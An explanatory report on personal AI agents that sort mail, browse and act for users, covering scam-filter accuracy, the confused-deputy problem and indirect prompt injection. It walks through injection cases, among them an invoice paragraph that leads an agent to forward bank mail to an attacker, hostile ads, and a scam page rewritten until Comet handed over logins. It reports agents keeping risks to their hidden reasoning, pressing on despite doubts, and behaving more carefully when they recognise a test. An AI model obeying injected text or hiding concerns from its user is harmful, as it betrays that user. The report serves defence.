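# Personal AI agents between people and the network: filtering, compromise and trust

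## What does it mean to reach the network through a personal agent?

A personal agent is software built on a language model that reads online material and takes actions for one person. It can read the person's mail, open web pages, fill in forms and send messages, often through accounts the person has already signed in to. Several companies released web browsers with built-in agents in 2025, and by autumn 2026 OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta all offered some kind of agent.

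Someone who uses a personal agent deals with less of the network directly, because the agent chooses part of what they read and does part of what they would otherwise do by hand. The agent could protect them by intercepting fraudulent messages before they see them. But it could also expose them to harm, because anyone who takes control of it gains some control over their mail, their accounts and their understanding of events.

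The idea of reaching the network through an agent is older than language models, since web engineers have long called a browser a "user agent". *Web User Agents* (2026), a draft from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, applies the term to any software that interacts with outside websites on behalf of its user, including generative AI systems that summarise pages or perform automated actions. The draft also lists a user agent's duties to its user, which are to protect them from harmful pages, be honest about what it is doing, and put their interests ahead of those of the company that made it. W3C has not endorsed the draft, so it isn't binding, but the duties are a reasonable standard for judging a personal agent.

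Researchers were studying software that takes over a person's chores in the 1990s. Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab published "Agents that reduce work and information overload" in Communications of the ACM (1994). In passages preserved in Elon University's database of predictions, she objected that computers made people start every task explicitly and monitor every event. She proposed programs that would act as a personal assistant and learn the job from their user. A year later, she acknowledged that anyone who delegates, to a human or a program, gives up some accuracy, and that trust in an agent "has to be earned", as Elon University quotes her. Her prototypes learned from their own user and from agents that served other users. Present-day agents take direction from text, and strangers write much of the text they read.

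### From a request to an action

A language model is a program that takes in text, and often images, and produces text that continues it. Its developers train it first on a very large body of writing and then to follow instructions. A model alone cannot open a web page or move money, because it only outputs text. The harness is the ordinary program code around the model that supplies its input and acts on its output. A tool call is a piece of model output, in a fixed format, that names an action and its details. The harness recognises the format, performs the action and adds the result to the model's next input.

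Agents use several kinds of tools. Some let the agent operate a screen as a person would. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* describes ChatGPT reading the screen, clicking and typing. Others query a mail or calendar service directly. Websites can now supply tools too, and according to OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app*, these work within the user's signed-in session on that site. The agent follows the same cycle in each case. Tom's Guide's *Ditch the data center* describes giving the software a goal, some tools and permission, after which it reasons, acts, checks the result and repeats until the job is done.

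Suppose a person asks an agent, in one request, to sort their inbox, pay the plumber's invoice and book a train for Friday. The harness assembles the first input from the maker's standing instructions, a list of available tools and the request. The model outputs a tool call for the unread messages. The harness fetches them with access the person granted earlier and appends their text to the input. The model then outputs calls that label some messages, archive others and leave a few at the top.

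One message is the invoice, so the next call opens the attachment, and the model finds the sum and the account number. Further calls open the bank's website and fill in a payment form. The harness may pause here and ask the person to confirm. For the train, the agent opens a booking site, reads the timetable, compares fares and enters the passenger's name. The loop ends when the model produces an ordinary reply instead of a tool call. The person then reads that the inbox is in order, the plumber has been paid and the train leaves at 8:14.

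The account number came from the invoice, not from anything the person typed, and the departure time came from the booking site. The model's input combined the person's request with text by dozens of authors, and the model had to infer from all of it what to do next.

### Filtering, acting and holding credentials

The agent in this example filters what reaches the user, acts on the network for them, and holds the credentials it needs to do so. An attacker has a different reason to target each role.

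Whoever controls the filter can influence what the person knows. Suppose the plumber writes again to say that someone has broken into his mail account and that the invoice is false. If an attacker gets the agent to file this warning among the newsletters, the person will not see it in time. An attacker can also get a forged bank notice to the top of the inbox, where the agent's summary makes it look more credible. Neither attack requires the agent to spend money or send anything.

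An attacker who controls the agent's outward actions can do things that other people will attribute to the user, such as paying the wrong account or messaging colleagues from the user's real address. These actions often leave a record, in a bank statement or a sent mail folder, and the attacker has to steer the agent again for each new one.

Credentials are more useful to an attacker because a stolen password or session file can work after the task is over, from another computer and without the agent. In *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*, a notice about closing its Atlas browser, OpenAI told users to share exported cookie and session files only with recipients they trusted, and to understand what access the files might provide. An attacker can also get credentials without deceiving a model, by breaking into the machine that stores them.

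An agent that combines these roles can do more harm than an agent with only one. Under hostile control, it could pay the wrong account and then hide the payment by archiving the bank's confirmation message. An agent that only sorts mail could still mislead its user, but it could not make the payment.

How much the filter matters depends on what else the person looks at. Under partial mediation, the person still browses, by opening the inbox now and then or watching the page while the agent works on it. Under full mediation, they see only what the agent passes on. The same person might have partial mediation for banking, because they check their account every evening, and full mediation for train timetables, which they leave to the agent.

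Full mediation offers the most protection in principle, because a hostile page cannot frighten or charm a person who never sees it. It also removes the person's independent view, which is the easiest way to notice that the agent has left something out. Partial mediation keeps that check but leaves the person exposed to whatever they open themselves.

### The four forms in use

Personal agents come in four main forms, which differ in where the agent runs and whose logins it uses. The products change quickly, and the details here are as of mid-October 2026.

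Google builds its agent into Chrome, where the auto browse feature can fill shopping carts and make reservations. Business Today's *ChatGPT takes on Google Gemini in Chrome with new AI features* reports that Google limits the feature to paying AI Pro and Ultra subscribers in the United States and India, in English, on Android and desktop computers.

In October 2025, OpenAI also launched a separate browser, Atlas, with ChatGPT built in. The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026) reported in July that it would close, and Atlas stopped working on 9 August 2026. OpenAI moved Atlas's functions into ChatGPT, whose desktop app now includes a browser, and pointed people who wanted help inside Chrome to an extension.

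That extension is the current example of the second form, an add-on to the browser that a person already uses. OpenAI expanded it on 15 October 2026. According to Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT gains control of Chrome tabs to fill forms and send messages*, the extension can only read open tabs in Chat, but in Work mode it can also send messages, fill in forms and download files. OpenAI says the extension is available on every ChatGPT plan, though Rijo found it unclear which plans include control of tabs. It can act on sites where the user has already signed in, such as Gmail or LinkedIn, and its page in Chrome's extension store showed about 7 million users, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT for Chrome So It Can Read Your Tabs*.

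An agent can also run on the provider's machines. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes a browser that runs on a computer in the cloud and is available on every paid plan except the cheap one, Go. The agent keeps working after the person closes their laptop, and pauses when it needs a sign-in or a confirmation. Since 25 August, the person has been able to type a password into a special form, and OpenAI says the model never sees it. The signed-in session stays on OpenAI's computer, as Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* points out. In MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature*, a reviewer signed in to two sites from an iPhone and found the agent could then use both from a Mac.

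The fourth form runs on the user's own computer. The best-known example is OpenClaw, a free open-source agent now under an independent foundation. TechSpot's *OpenClaw 2.0 lands with an easier setup and a rebuilt browser app* (2026) covered its second major version at the end of August. Users delegate tasks to OpenClaw through messaging apps such as Telegram and WhatsApp, which puts them close to full mediation for those tasks.

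The phrase "on the user's own computer" can mislead. Xataka's *Hace un año instalé OpenClaw y he matado más agentes que Tamagotchis*, a Spanish journalist's account of a year with the program, explains that the model usually runs elsewhere and that the user reaches it through a paid service. The harness and the credentials stay on the user's computer, but the text of the mail goes to the model provider. OpenClaw can instead use a local model, which keeps the text on the computer, but Tom's Guide warns that the small models that fit on an ordinary laptop get confused by complex tasks.

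The main security question for any of these products is whose session the agent uses. According to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*, the built-in browser starts with its own separate state, whereas the Chrome extension works with the user's existing profile, cookies and open tabs. A separate browser therefore starts with no access to the user's accounts, but it gains access as the user signs in to sites. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, any site the user signs in to through the built-in browser remains available to Claude in later sessions on that computer, according to *Use the built-in browser in Claude Cowork*.

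### What the browser's own protections assume

Browsers already defend against hostile websites with the same-origin policy, which stops code from one site reading or acting on another site's content. *The Web Origin Concept* (Barth, 2011), the internet standard on the subject, defines an origin by its scheme (for instance, whether the connection is encrypted), host name and port number. Code from one page can generally use the contents of another only if all three match, so a script on a newsletter's page cannot read the bank page in the next tab. The policy restricts sending requests to other origins less than reading the responses, because blocking every such request would stop people from following links.

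The policy restricts code that arrives with web pages, but it lets a person read a number on one site and type it into another. A personal agent does this copying for the person, so the browser gives it the same freedom. Barth also describes an image as passive content that carries no authority, unlike a script, which carries the full authority of its origin. This is true when a browser only displays the image, but once a model reads the words in an image or an email, those words can affect what happens at the bank.

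After a person signs in, a website normally gives the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser returns with every later request. This creates a logged-in session, in which the website treats whatever the browser sends as coming from the account holder. A bank that relies on the session alone cannot distinguish the person's click from the agent's, or find out whose text led to the click. Hiding the password from the model is sensible, but the agent can still make a payment inside an open session without it.

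Computer scientists call a program in this position a confused deputy, meaning a program with legitimate authority that another party tricks into misusing it. The term comes from Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a story about Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. Its system had a compiler, a program that translates source code into runnable form, and users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the operators had given it permission to write to any file there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. When a user named the billing file as the place for debugging output, the operating system checked the compiler's permission and allowed the write, and the billing information was lost.

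Hardy could not blame the code, which was correct until the operators added the licence. He concluded that the compiler ran with "authority stemming from two sources", its invoker and its own licence, and had no way to specify which one it was using for a given file. A personal agent has the same problem because it holds the user's authority over mail and money but takes in text from people who have no such authority. The agent's problem is worse because the author of an email can supply whole sentences of instructions, while Hardy's user could supply only a file name.

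In a prompt injection, instructions placed in untrusted content lead the model to do something its user did not ask for. Untrusted content is any text, image or file whose author is neither the user nor the maker of the agent. In the running example, a line in the invoice could lead the agent to forward the person's mail to a stranger. The resemblance to Hardy's case suggests where a remedy might lie.

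His remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants permission to write to it. The user hands the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler writes to it without using its own licence. The equivalent for the agent would be permission to pay one payee up to one sum. A trusted component outside the model, such as a reference monitor, would enforce it. But somebody has to fill in the payee. The person who asks an agent to pay the plumber's invoice is hoping not to look up the account number, and if the agent takes it from the invoice, the author of the invoice has chosen where the money goes.

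## Can the agent keep harmful material away from the person?

A personal agent could protect its user by reading their mail and web pages before they do. It can read every message to the end, compare the sender's address with earlier mail and look up whether a company exists, all without getting tired or hurried. It can also pass on a summary instead of the original. The potential benefit is large, as *ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites an industry estimate that scams cost victims $442 billion in one year.

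A filtering agent can fail by letting a fraud through or by holding back something the person needed to see. Reducing one kind of error often increases the other.

### How filters decide

The simplest filter is a blocklist, a list of addresses already known to be harmful. Somebody has to find each harmful site before the list can block it. Phishing sites, for example, impersonate a trusted organisation to get passwords, card numbers or money. Wu and colleagues cite research which found that Google Safe Browsing, the service behind Chrome's warnings, flagged fewer than one in five phishing sites, with an average delay of 4.5 days. Many malicious sites don't last that long; Bawa, Lim and Lu (2025) report in *Using AI to stop tech support scams in Chrome* that Google has found the average one exists for less than ten minutes.

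Scam links in text messages often escape detection too. Lu and Butler (2026), in *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million*, extracted 31,288 links from scam messages that people had posted on Reddit and checked them with VirusTotal, which collects verdicts from more than 70 antivirus products. Of these links, 22,344 had never been analysed, and 64% of the rest had not been flagged by any product. Allowing only approved sites would not solve the problem, because, as text/plain's *AI Injection Attacks* points out, many reputable sites carry comments and advertisements by strangers.

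A classifier trained on examples can assess a site that nobody has reported. Phishpedia, a research system of this kind, compares the logo on a page with a reference list of brands and checks whether the page's address belongs to the matching brand. It can miss a site that imitates a company that isn't on the list.

A language model doesn't need such a list, and it can also consider whether an offer makes sense. Wu and colleagues document a sponsored Google result from 2026 that led to a fake Aldi shop selling a television on wheels. A model can take into account that the shop had a throwaway address and that the real supermarket chain did not sell such a television.

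Summarising a message can help even when the agent has not recognised it as fraud, because the person reads a calm sentence about what the sender wants, without a countdown clock or a link. But the person then depends on how the agent words the summary and on what its maker has instructed it to leave out.

Google already combines several methods. Since version 137, released in May 2025, Chrome has used Gemini Nano, a small language model that runs on the user's device. Bawa and colleagues explain that when a page shows certain behaviour typical of tech support scams, such as trying to lock the keyboard, Chrome gives the page's contents to the model. The model extracts signals such as the page's apparent purpose, and Chrome sends these to Safe Browsing, which decides whether to warn the user. Chrome sends the signals to Google only for people who have turned on Enhanced Protection. Because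 the model runs on the device, it receives the page the victim would see, even if the site shows something harmless to Google's crawlers.

Android phones have a similar feature for text messages and calls. Google has extended the message version to more than 20 countries, according to its *Staying One Step Ahead*. The call version reached Samsung's phone app in February, according to Android Authority's *Google's Scam Detection is now on the Galaxy S26* (2026). Users have to switch on the call version, and Google's *Use Scam Detection* warns that it is "not 100% accurate". Google also claims in *How we’re using AI to combat the latest scams* that it has cut scams impersonating airline customer service in Search by more than 80%. That is Google's own figure for one type of scam, so it is weak evidence of how well filtering works in general.

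### What the tests found

A filter's detection rate is the share of hostile items it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags. Neither rate is informative alone, since a filter that flagged everything would have a perfect detection rate.

Several research groups have measured both rates for language models. Ji and Kim (2025), in *How Can We Effectively Use LLMs for Phishing Detection?*, tested models on 19,131 phishing sites from 2024 and 243 legitimate ones. Lu and Butler gave four models 175,430 scam conversations and a set of ordinary chats, and asked whether each text looked like a scam. *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) tests three models on emails in several languages. Wu and colleagues rebuilt 363 reported scam sites and 53 legitimate ones, then asked six models to explore each site and judge it.

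| Test | Filter | Hostile items flagged | Harmless items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and Kim, websites | GPT-4.1 | 93.9% | 2.9% |
| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 90.5% | 6.2% |
| | Phishpedia (classifier) | 35.2% | 2.5% |
| Lu and Butler, text messages | Llama 3.3 | 93.1% | 0.5% |
| *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* | Claude Sonnet 4, English | 88.9% | 2.4% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4, Bangla | 100% | 30.6% |
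| Wu and colleagues, websites | Six models | 88–100% | 0–9% |

The best language models caught far more phishing than the classifiers. Phishpedia missed more than half of the phishing sites even after Ji and Kim added 190 brands to its reference list.

The false-positive rates are less certain. GPT-4.1's 2.9% is seven mistakes among 243 sites. The model also answered "uncertain" for another 22% of the legitimate sites, and a real product would have to handle those cases. Lu and Butler's harmless messages were casual conversations, which are probably easier to tell from fraud than a genuine bank alert.

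Newer and more specialised models did not always do better. In Lu and Butler's test, GPT-5 missed 18.8% of the scams, compared with 6.9% for the older Llama 3.3. GPT-5 also refused to assess 6,149 scam messages because of content such as profanity, which suggests that a scammer could evade it by including profanity. A model specially trained to detect fraud flagged 60.2% of the harmless messages.

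Other tests found that special training helped. In *SCRIPTMIND* (2026), commercial models had an average false-positive rate of 24% on scam conversations, compared with 2% for small models trained for the task. In *An LLM-based Chain-of-Response Counter-Scam System* (2026), which also argues for training on scam data, Gemini flagged 351 harmless messages as scams. The results may differ because special training works best on material like the training examples. Topcuoglu, Akhavani and colleagues found in *Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection* (2026) that a trained classifier performed poorly on unfamiliar scams, while general language models did better.

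All these rates come from fixed collections of material, so they do not measure adaptive attacks, which are designed or tuned against a particular defence. A fraudster who can test a message on the filter first will keep rewriting it until it passes. *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* also reports that separate attacks on the filters, including refined wording, inserted instructions and changes of language, succeeded 10–40% of the time.

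### Why most alarms can be false

Even a filter with a low false-positive rate can raise mostly false alarms, because hostile messages are rare. Suppose 100,000 messages arrive and 100 of them are hostile. A filter with a 99% detection rate flags 99 of the hostile messages. If its false-positive rate is 1%, it also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. The share of its alarms that are right is

99 / (99 + 999) ≈ 9%.

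Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% leaves about 100 false alarms and raises the share of alarms that are real to about 50%. Lu and Butler note that production spam filters typically keep false positives and false negatives each below 1%, but in this example a 1% false-positive rate is too high for the agent to hide messages because of an alarm.

The effect appears in the email test. Two thirds of Claude Sonnet 4's alarms in English were correct, compared with 9% in the example above, but its detection and false-positive rates imply that about one email in 20 in the test was phishing. At the example's rate of one in 1,000, fewer than 4% of its alarms would be correct.

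One remedy is to check only the messages most likely to be hostile. The Stack reports that Android's scam detection analyses only messages and calls from people who are not in the user's contacts. Suppose nine tenths of the messages in the example come from known contacts, and all the hostile ones come from strangers. The filter then checks 10,000 messages and raises 99 correct alarms and 99 false ones, so half its alarms are correct even with a 1% false-positive rate. However, it would miss a false invoice sent from the plumber's hacked account.

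The harm from a false alarm also depends on what the agent does next. If it attaches a warning label, 999 false alarms waste the person's attention and may teach them to ignore the labels. If it hides the messages, the person loses 999 legitimate ones, and under full mediation they may never find out.

An agent's main advantage over an ordinary spam filter is that it could investigate a suspicious message before deciding what to do with it. Current models don't reliably do this. When Wu and colleagues explicitly allowed two models to consult other websites, neither did so in 100 attempts.

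### When the agent is the one shopping

A model can also identify a scam site more easily when asked to check it than when doing another task. In 2025, Guardio, a company that sells protection against online scams, tested Comet, Perplexity's browser with a built-in agent. According to Guardio's *Scamlexity*, the testers used an AI website builder to create a fake Walmart shop, opened it in Comet and asked the agent to buy an Apple Watch. In some runs the agent put the watch in the basket, filled in the saved address and card details, and completed the purchase without asking for confirmation. In others it refused, or left the checkout to the user.

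Guardio's test shows that Comet could make the purchase, and that the outcome varied between runs with the same request. Guardio doesn't say how many runs ended in each way, and it has a commercial interest in the problem. Its testers also chose the shop, so the test doesn't show that Comet would have picked it from search results.

Wu and colleagues measured how often agents fail this way. They gave agents ordinary tasks on their rebuilt scam sites, such as booking a rental or downloading a program, and counted an agent as deceived if it took the final harmful step. The deception rate ranged from 11% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 35% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Agents were deceived in 28% of scams that asked for payment, but in only 2% of those that asked for passwords, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet.

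The same models recognised 97% of the scam sites when asked directly, including 95% of the sites that had deceived them. The two experiments used different instructions, so this doesn't prove that the agents had recognised the fraud when they paid. But the agents had mentioned a specific risk in 45% of the cases in which they were deceived. One questioned a deposit to a private landlord, then sent it even though the site stated that the money would not count towards the rent.

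When the researchers added one sentence warning three of the models that some sites may be scams and telling them to check before paying, the models were deceived 24 percentage points less often. Their completion of legitimate tasks fell by only 3 points. Much of the failure therefore seems to come from inattention to the risk, and makers of agents could address some of that with little effort. The test sites may have been easier than real ones, though, because the researchers made sure that a decisive warning sign appeared before every payment. They also had no human comparison group, so the results don't show whether people would have done better.

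Guardio later tested Comet against a scam site that, unlike these, adapted to the agent. The site was a fake pet shop that asked for a login before a refund. *AgenticBlabbering* describes how the testers intercepted the traffic between the browser and Perplexity's servers, which included the agent's reasons for distrusting the page. An AI program rewrote the page to remove each objection and tested it on Comet again. Comet rejected the first three versions but accepted the fourth, after less than four minutes, and handed over the user's login details.

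This was a single demonstration against one product, but it shows how a fraudster could refine a page by testing it on their own copy of an agent, then use it on everyone else who has that agent. Guardio recommends that agents stop without explaining why. That would make the testing less useful to fraudsters, but users would lose the explanation they need to recognise a false alarm.

### Missing context

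Some messages don't contain enough information for anyone to judge them. Topcuoglu and colleagues collected 2,742 samples and labelled each one as a scam, clean or uncertain. They used "uncertain" for the 802 samples (29%) that even expert annotators could not judge without outside information, such as the sender's address. The two best of the nine models scored only 64% and 65% on the three-way choice. These models are now old, but newer ones would lack the same information.

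A personal agent can fill some of these gaps. A parcel notice is more credible if the person has ordered something, and an agent with access to their mailbox can look for the order. It has no record of an order made by telephone, or of the plumber mentioning his new bank account while fixing the sink. It could ask, but asking about every doubtful message would hand back much of the work the person had delegated.

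Sometimes the information an agent needs to recognise a scam doesn't exist yet. A wrong-number scam begins with a friendly message that seems to have reached the wrong person, and the request for money comes much later. In Lu and Butler's test, models misclassified these scams most often. An agent that follows the whole conversation is more likely to recognise the scam, but by then the person may already trust the stranger.

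The agent may also misunderstand what its user would accept. In the ScamWorld tests, agents that expressed a concern but went ahead cited the user's request as their reason in 317 of 354 cases. Some treated a spending limit as approval for unexpected fees. Agents that stopped often argued that the same kind of request did not authorise the site's terms. A person who says "book it, up to $200" has probably not considered a non-refundable deposit to a stranger, so the instruction doesn't establish whether they would accept one.

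### What a summary loses

A summary can remove the clues that would have alerted the person. Guardio used a new ProtonMail address to send Comet an email made to look like it came from Wells Fargo, a US bank, with a link to a real phishing page. Comet listed the email as a task from the bank, opened the link and helped the user fill in the login form. The user never saw the sender's address. This is worse than having no filter, because the agent's involvement made the fraud more credible.

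The agent can also fail to tell the person about its own concerns. Wu and colleagues examined 220 cases in which an agent noted a specific concern in its final steps and then took the harmful action anyway. In 164 of them, the concern appeared in the model's reasoning but not in any of its responses, so someone who read only the responses would have had no warning.

An accurate summary can still mislead. One agent in the same tests reported that an investment plan offered a total return of 8,000% after 450 days, and used the same sentence structure to say that it would click to continue. A reader who stopped to think about the number could have seen the problem, but the agent presented it as a routine detail. An agent could attach the sender's address and original wording to each summary, which would preserve more of the evidence but expose the person to some of the material again.

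### The filter has to read the attack

Unlike a blocklist, which only compares addresses, a language model has to read the fraudster's text before judging it. That exposes the filter to prompt injection, and the fraudster can hide the injected text in parts of a page that people never see.

In *Clouding the Mirror*, Koide, Nakano and Chiba (2026) measured how well text inserted into a phishing page can defeat AI filters. They built imitation login pages for ten well-known brands, and all four models they tested identified the pages as phishing. They then added text meant to change or disrupt the verdict. With a simple prompt, GPT-5 failed to give the correct answer on 39.9% of the altered pages, and the other models did worse. The failures included wrong answers, refusals and output that the surrounding program could not use.

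The researchers then added defences by telling the model to treat everything on the page as untrusted, supplying the real addresses of known brands and checking the format of its answer. GPT-5's failure rate fell to 0.3%. On real phishing sites with inserted text, it fell from 52.0% to 8.9%, while GPT-5 wrongly flagged 1.2% of 250 legitimate sites. The defences worked less well for weaker models, and one of them, Gemma 3, flagged a quarter of the legitimate sites. The researchers used the same attack messages with and without the defences, so an attacker who adapted to the defences might do better than these figures suggest.

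Better models don't remove the difficulty. Koide and colleagues point out that stronger image recognition may help a model identify a fake page, but it also lets the model read attack text too faint for a person to notice. Developers can add another filter for prompt injection, but if that filter is also a language model, it has to read the same text. For this reason, Iqbal (2026) argues in *What It Is, Not What It Says* that security cannot rest on the model's judgment, and that code outside the model must limit what the model can do after an attack succeeds.

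Those limits matter more for a personal agent than for a filter that only classifies content. Chrome's on-device model produces signals for a warning system, so a page that deceives it may avoid a warning but does not gain control of the browser. A personal agent may use a single model both to judge a message and to operate the mailbox.

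## How does hostile content take control of the agent?

An attacker can take over an agent without talking to it, by leaving instructions where the agent will read them. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection. In *WASP*, Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) credit Greshake and colleagues with first demonstrating it in 2023, by showing that instructions in retrieved data could override an application's original ones.

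### One sequence of tokens

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words converted to numbers. The harness joins all the model's input, from the maker's standing instructions to the latest web page, into one sequence. The model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software around it picks one, adds it to the end and repeats the process until the output is complete. Any token in the input can affect those probabilities, whoever wrote it.

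The harness marks where each part of the model's input begins, but the model reads those marks as tokens too. They affect its behavior only because it saw many examples in training where it should follow instructions after one mark but not after another. This training gives the model a tendency, which an attacker can look for wording to overcome. A browser enforcing the same-origin policy instead applies a fixed comparison and gets the same answer every time.

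An agent's tendency to follow instructions it finds would be hard to replace with a strict rule, because a useful agent has to follow some of them. A booking form may require a fare to be chosen before a name is entered, and an invoice includes instructions on which account to pay. Someone who delegates these errands wants the agent to follow both. The agent should ignore instructions that serve somebody else's purpose, but it has to work out what the person meant in order to recognise them.

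### From the invoice to the outbox

Suppose an attacker has broken into the plumber's mail account and sends the invoice from there. Below the amount due he writes, in the style of an accounts department, that the payment cannot go through until the customer forwards their recent correspondence with the bank to a certain address. As before, the person has asked the agent to sort the inbox, pay the invoice and book the train.

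1. The model outputs a tool call to open the attachment. The harness runs it and appends the invoice to the model's input, including the extra paragraph.
2. The model calculates its next output from the whole sequence. The paragraph appears to concern the payment the person asked for, so the model outputs a search for messages from the bank.
3. The harness recognises a valid tool call and runs it. The person granted access to the mailbox earlier, so nothing blocks the search.
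4. The bank's messages are now in the input as well. The model outputs a call that sends them to the attacker's address, and the mail service accepts it as coming from the account holder.
5. The model returns to the original errands. It pays the invoice, books the train and reports that both are done.

Like Hardy's compiler, the agent used one party's authority for another party's purpose. The attacker did not run code on the person's computer or steal their password. The person may not notice, because the agent also finished the errands they asked for.

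The attack can also fail at each step. The model might ignore the paragraph, search for the wrong messages or lose track of the address. Success rates therefore differ greatly between tests, depending on whether the first wrong step or the last counts as success.

### Where attackers can put the text

An attacker can reach the agent without sending the person anything, because many honest websites publish text by strangers. Evtimov and colleagues built their benchmark around such sites, using copies of a discussion forum and a code-sharing site where the attacker could only write posts and comments, as any user can.

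Attackers can also use advertisements. In *AdInject*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) placed advertisements on the pages of two standard tests for web agents. The advertisements could contain only text and a link, and the attackers knew neither which agent would visit nor what task it had. The text presented a click as necessary to continue. On one of the tests, simple agents using OpenAI's GPT-4o clicked in 73–94% of runs. The agents usually completed about as many of their original tasks as without the advertisement, so a user might not notice anything wrong. A click does little harm in itself, but the researchers counted it as success because the attacker controls the page that opens next. They did not measure what happened on that page.

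Once an injection works, the damage depends on what else the agent can read. In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) examined seven browsers with agents in January and February 2026. A frame is a window inside a page that shows content from another address. When asked about a page, four of the agents read frames from other sites: ChatGPT Atlas in its Agent Mode, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet.

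The same-origin policy in browsers normally prevents an advertisement inside a webmail page from reading the mail around it. But if the user asks the agent for a summary, the agent reads both, and text in the advertisement can lead it to enter the summary into a form that goes to the advertiser. The researchers demonstrated a similar theft on Atlas, in which a website took content from another site embedded in it. In such a browser, the policy's protection depends on how well the agent resists prompt injection.

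The study is better evidence of what a hijacked agent could reach than of how easily someone could hijack it. Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested simple instructions and did not search for sophisticated ones. OpenAI declined their report because it lacked a complete prompt injection attack. The version of the attack that embeds a bank's page also works only if the bank lets other sites embed it, which many security-conscious sites presumably do not. Atlas has since closed, but the other three products had the same access to frames when the researchers tested them.

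Some agents also read text that a person would never see. Atlas and Claude for Chrome read hidden elements on the test pages, while the agents in Chrome, Edge, Firefox and Comet did not. Firefox's AI Mode was the most restrictive because it receives only the text of the outer page, and only after the user clicks a button to summarise it. It was also the least capable, according to the two University of Washington researchers.

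An attack that fails at first may succeed later if the agent keeps notes between tasks. Roesner told the university that some agents mixed information from different sources, probably while compressing their memory. A hostile instruction that the model had ignored might then reappear with no record that it came from a stranger's post.

### From commands to persuasion

The earliest injections were direct commands. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) describes how an attacker could once edit a Wikipedia article to include instructions for visiting AI systems, and models would often follow them. Newer models are less vulnerable to this, so attackers have turned to social engineering, the manipulation that fraudsters use on people. OpenAI considers this the most effective kind of attack in the real world.

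One example is an email that outside researchers reported in 2025. It reads like a colleague's follow-up to a meeting about restructuring, with a short list of ordinary tasks for the recipient. It then claims that the recipient's AI assistant has full authorisation to collect an employee's name and address from the mailbox and submit them to a compliance system, which the attacker controls. In OpenAI's testing, the attack worked 50% of the time.

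The test conditions favoured the attacker. The request asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails in depth and check every source that might have information about a new employee process, and the hostile email appeared to be such a source. OpenAI doesn't give the number of runs, and a different request might have produced a different rate. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) had already advised users to make specific requests, because a broad one such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed" leaves more room for hidden instructions.

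An attack doesn't have to mention AI. In *When Bots Take the Bait*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested pages that would look like ordinary scams to a person, such as a customer survey with a prize draw that asks for a bank card number. They combined five kinds of persuasion, including urgency and rewards, with four harmful goals, such as getting the agent to download an untrusted file. The attacks succeeded in an average of 67.5% of tests across five open-source agents running on GPT-4o. The rate exceeded 80% when the page impersonated someone the user trusted.

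The researchers call these attacks AgentBait and treat them as separate from prompt injection. The difference matters more to the designer of a defence than to the user, because a filter that searches for commands addressed to an AI system would not flag the survey.

### How often attacks succeeded in tests

Published attack success rates range from zero to over 90%, partly because researchers count different things. In WASP, for example, agents often began the attacker's task but rarely finished it. OpenAI's o1 had the highest rates, with 85.7% for starting and 16.7% for finishing. The attacker's goals were concrete and harmful, such as deleting a project or gaining access to it, and most required several correct steps.

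*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* tested persuasion on six models by hiding instructions in parts of a web page. Small changes to the page or its context often doubled the attacks' success rate.

| Test | Models | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evtimov and colleagues | GPT-4o, o1, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and others | Agent starts the attacker's task | 16–86% |
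| | | Agent finishes it | 0–17% |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and 3.7, UI-TARS | Agent clicks the advertisement | Over 60% in most settings |
| Wu, Hong and colleagues | GPT-4o in five agents | Agent takes the harmful action | 67.5% on average |
| *It's a TRAP!* | Six models, including GPT-5 | Agent diverts from its task | 13–43%, average 25% |

The models in these tests are old by the standards of autumn 2026, so the rates are a poor guide to current products. The gap between how often the agents started an attack and how often they finished it is more useful. Evtimov and colleagues concluded that the agents were too clumsy to complete the attacks, and warned that more capable ones might do more harm unless their makers added protections. If agents stop being clumsy, they will finish a larger share of the attacks they start.

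Laboratory tests may also understate the risk, because models can recognise them and may act more carefully when they do. *WARP* examined 4,608 runs by six models on four published tests, including WASP. When asked, the models classified more than half of the runs on every test as evaluations. Adding a hint that the task was a test lowered the attack success rate by 10.9 percentage points on one of the four, while an unrelated hint of the same length did not. Nobody has established how large the effect is outside the laboratory.

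### Defences against an attacker who adapts

The easiest defence is to add text to the model's input. One method, Spotlighting, marks untrusted content so that the model can distinguish it from the rest of the input and ignore any instructions inside it. Another, Prompt Sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the untrusted content so that the request comes last. Developers can also train the model on examples of attacks. OpenAI trains its models to follow an "instruction hierarchy", in which instructions from trusted sources outrank those in a web page. Evtimov and colleagues still hijacked o1 and GPT-4o-mini, which both had this training.

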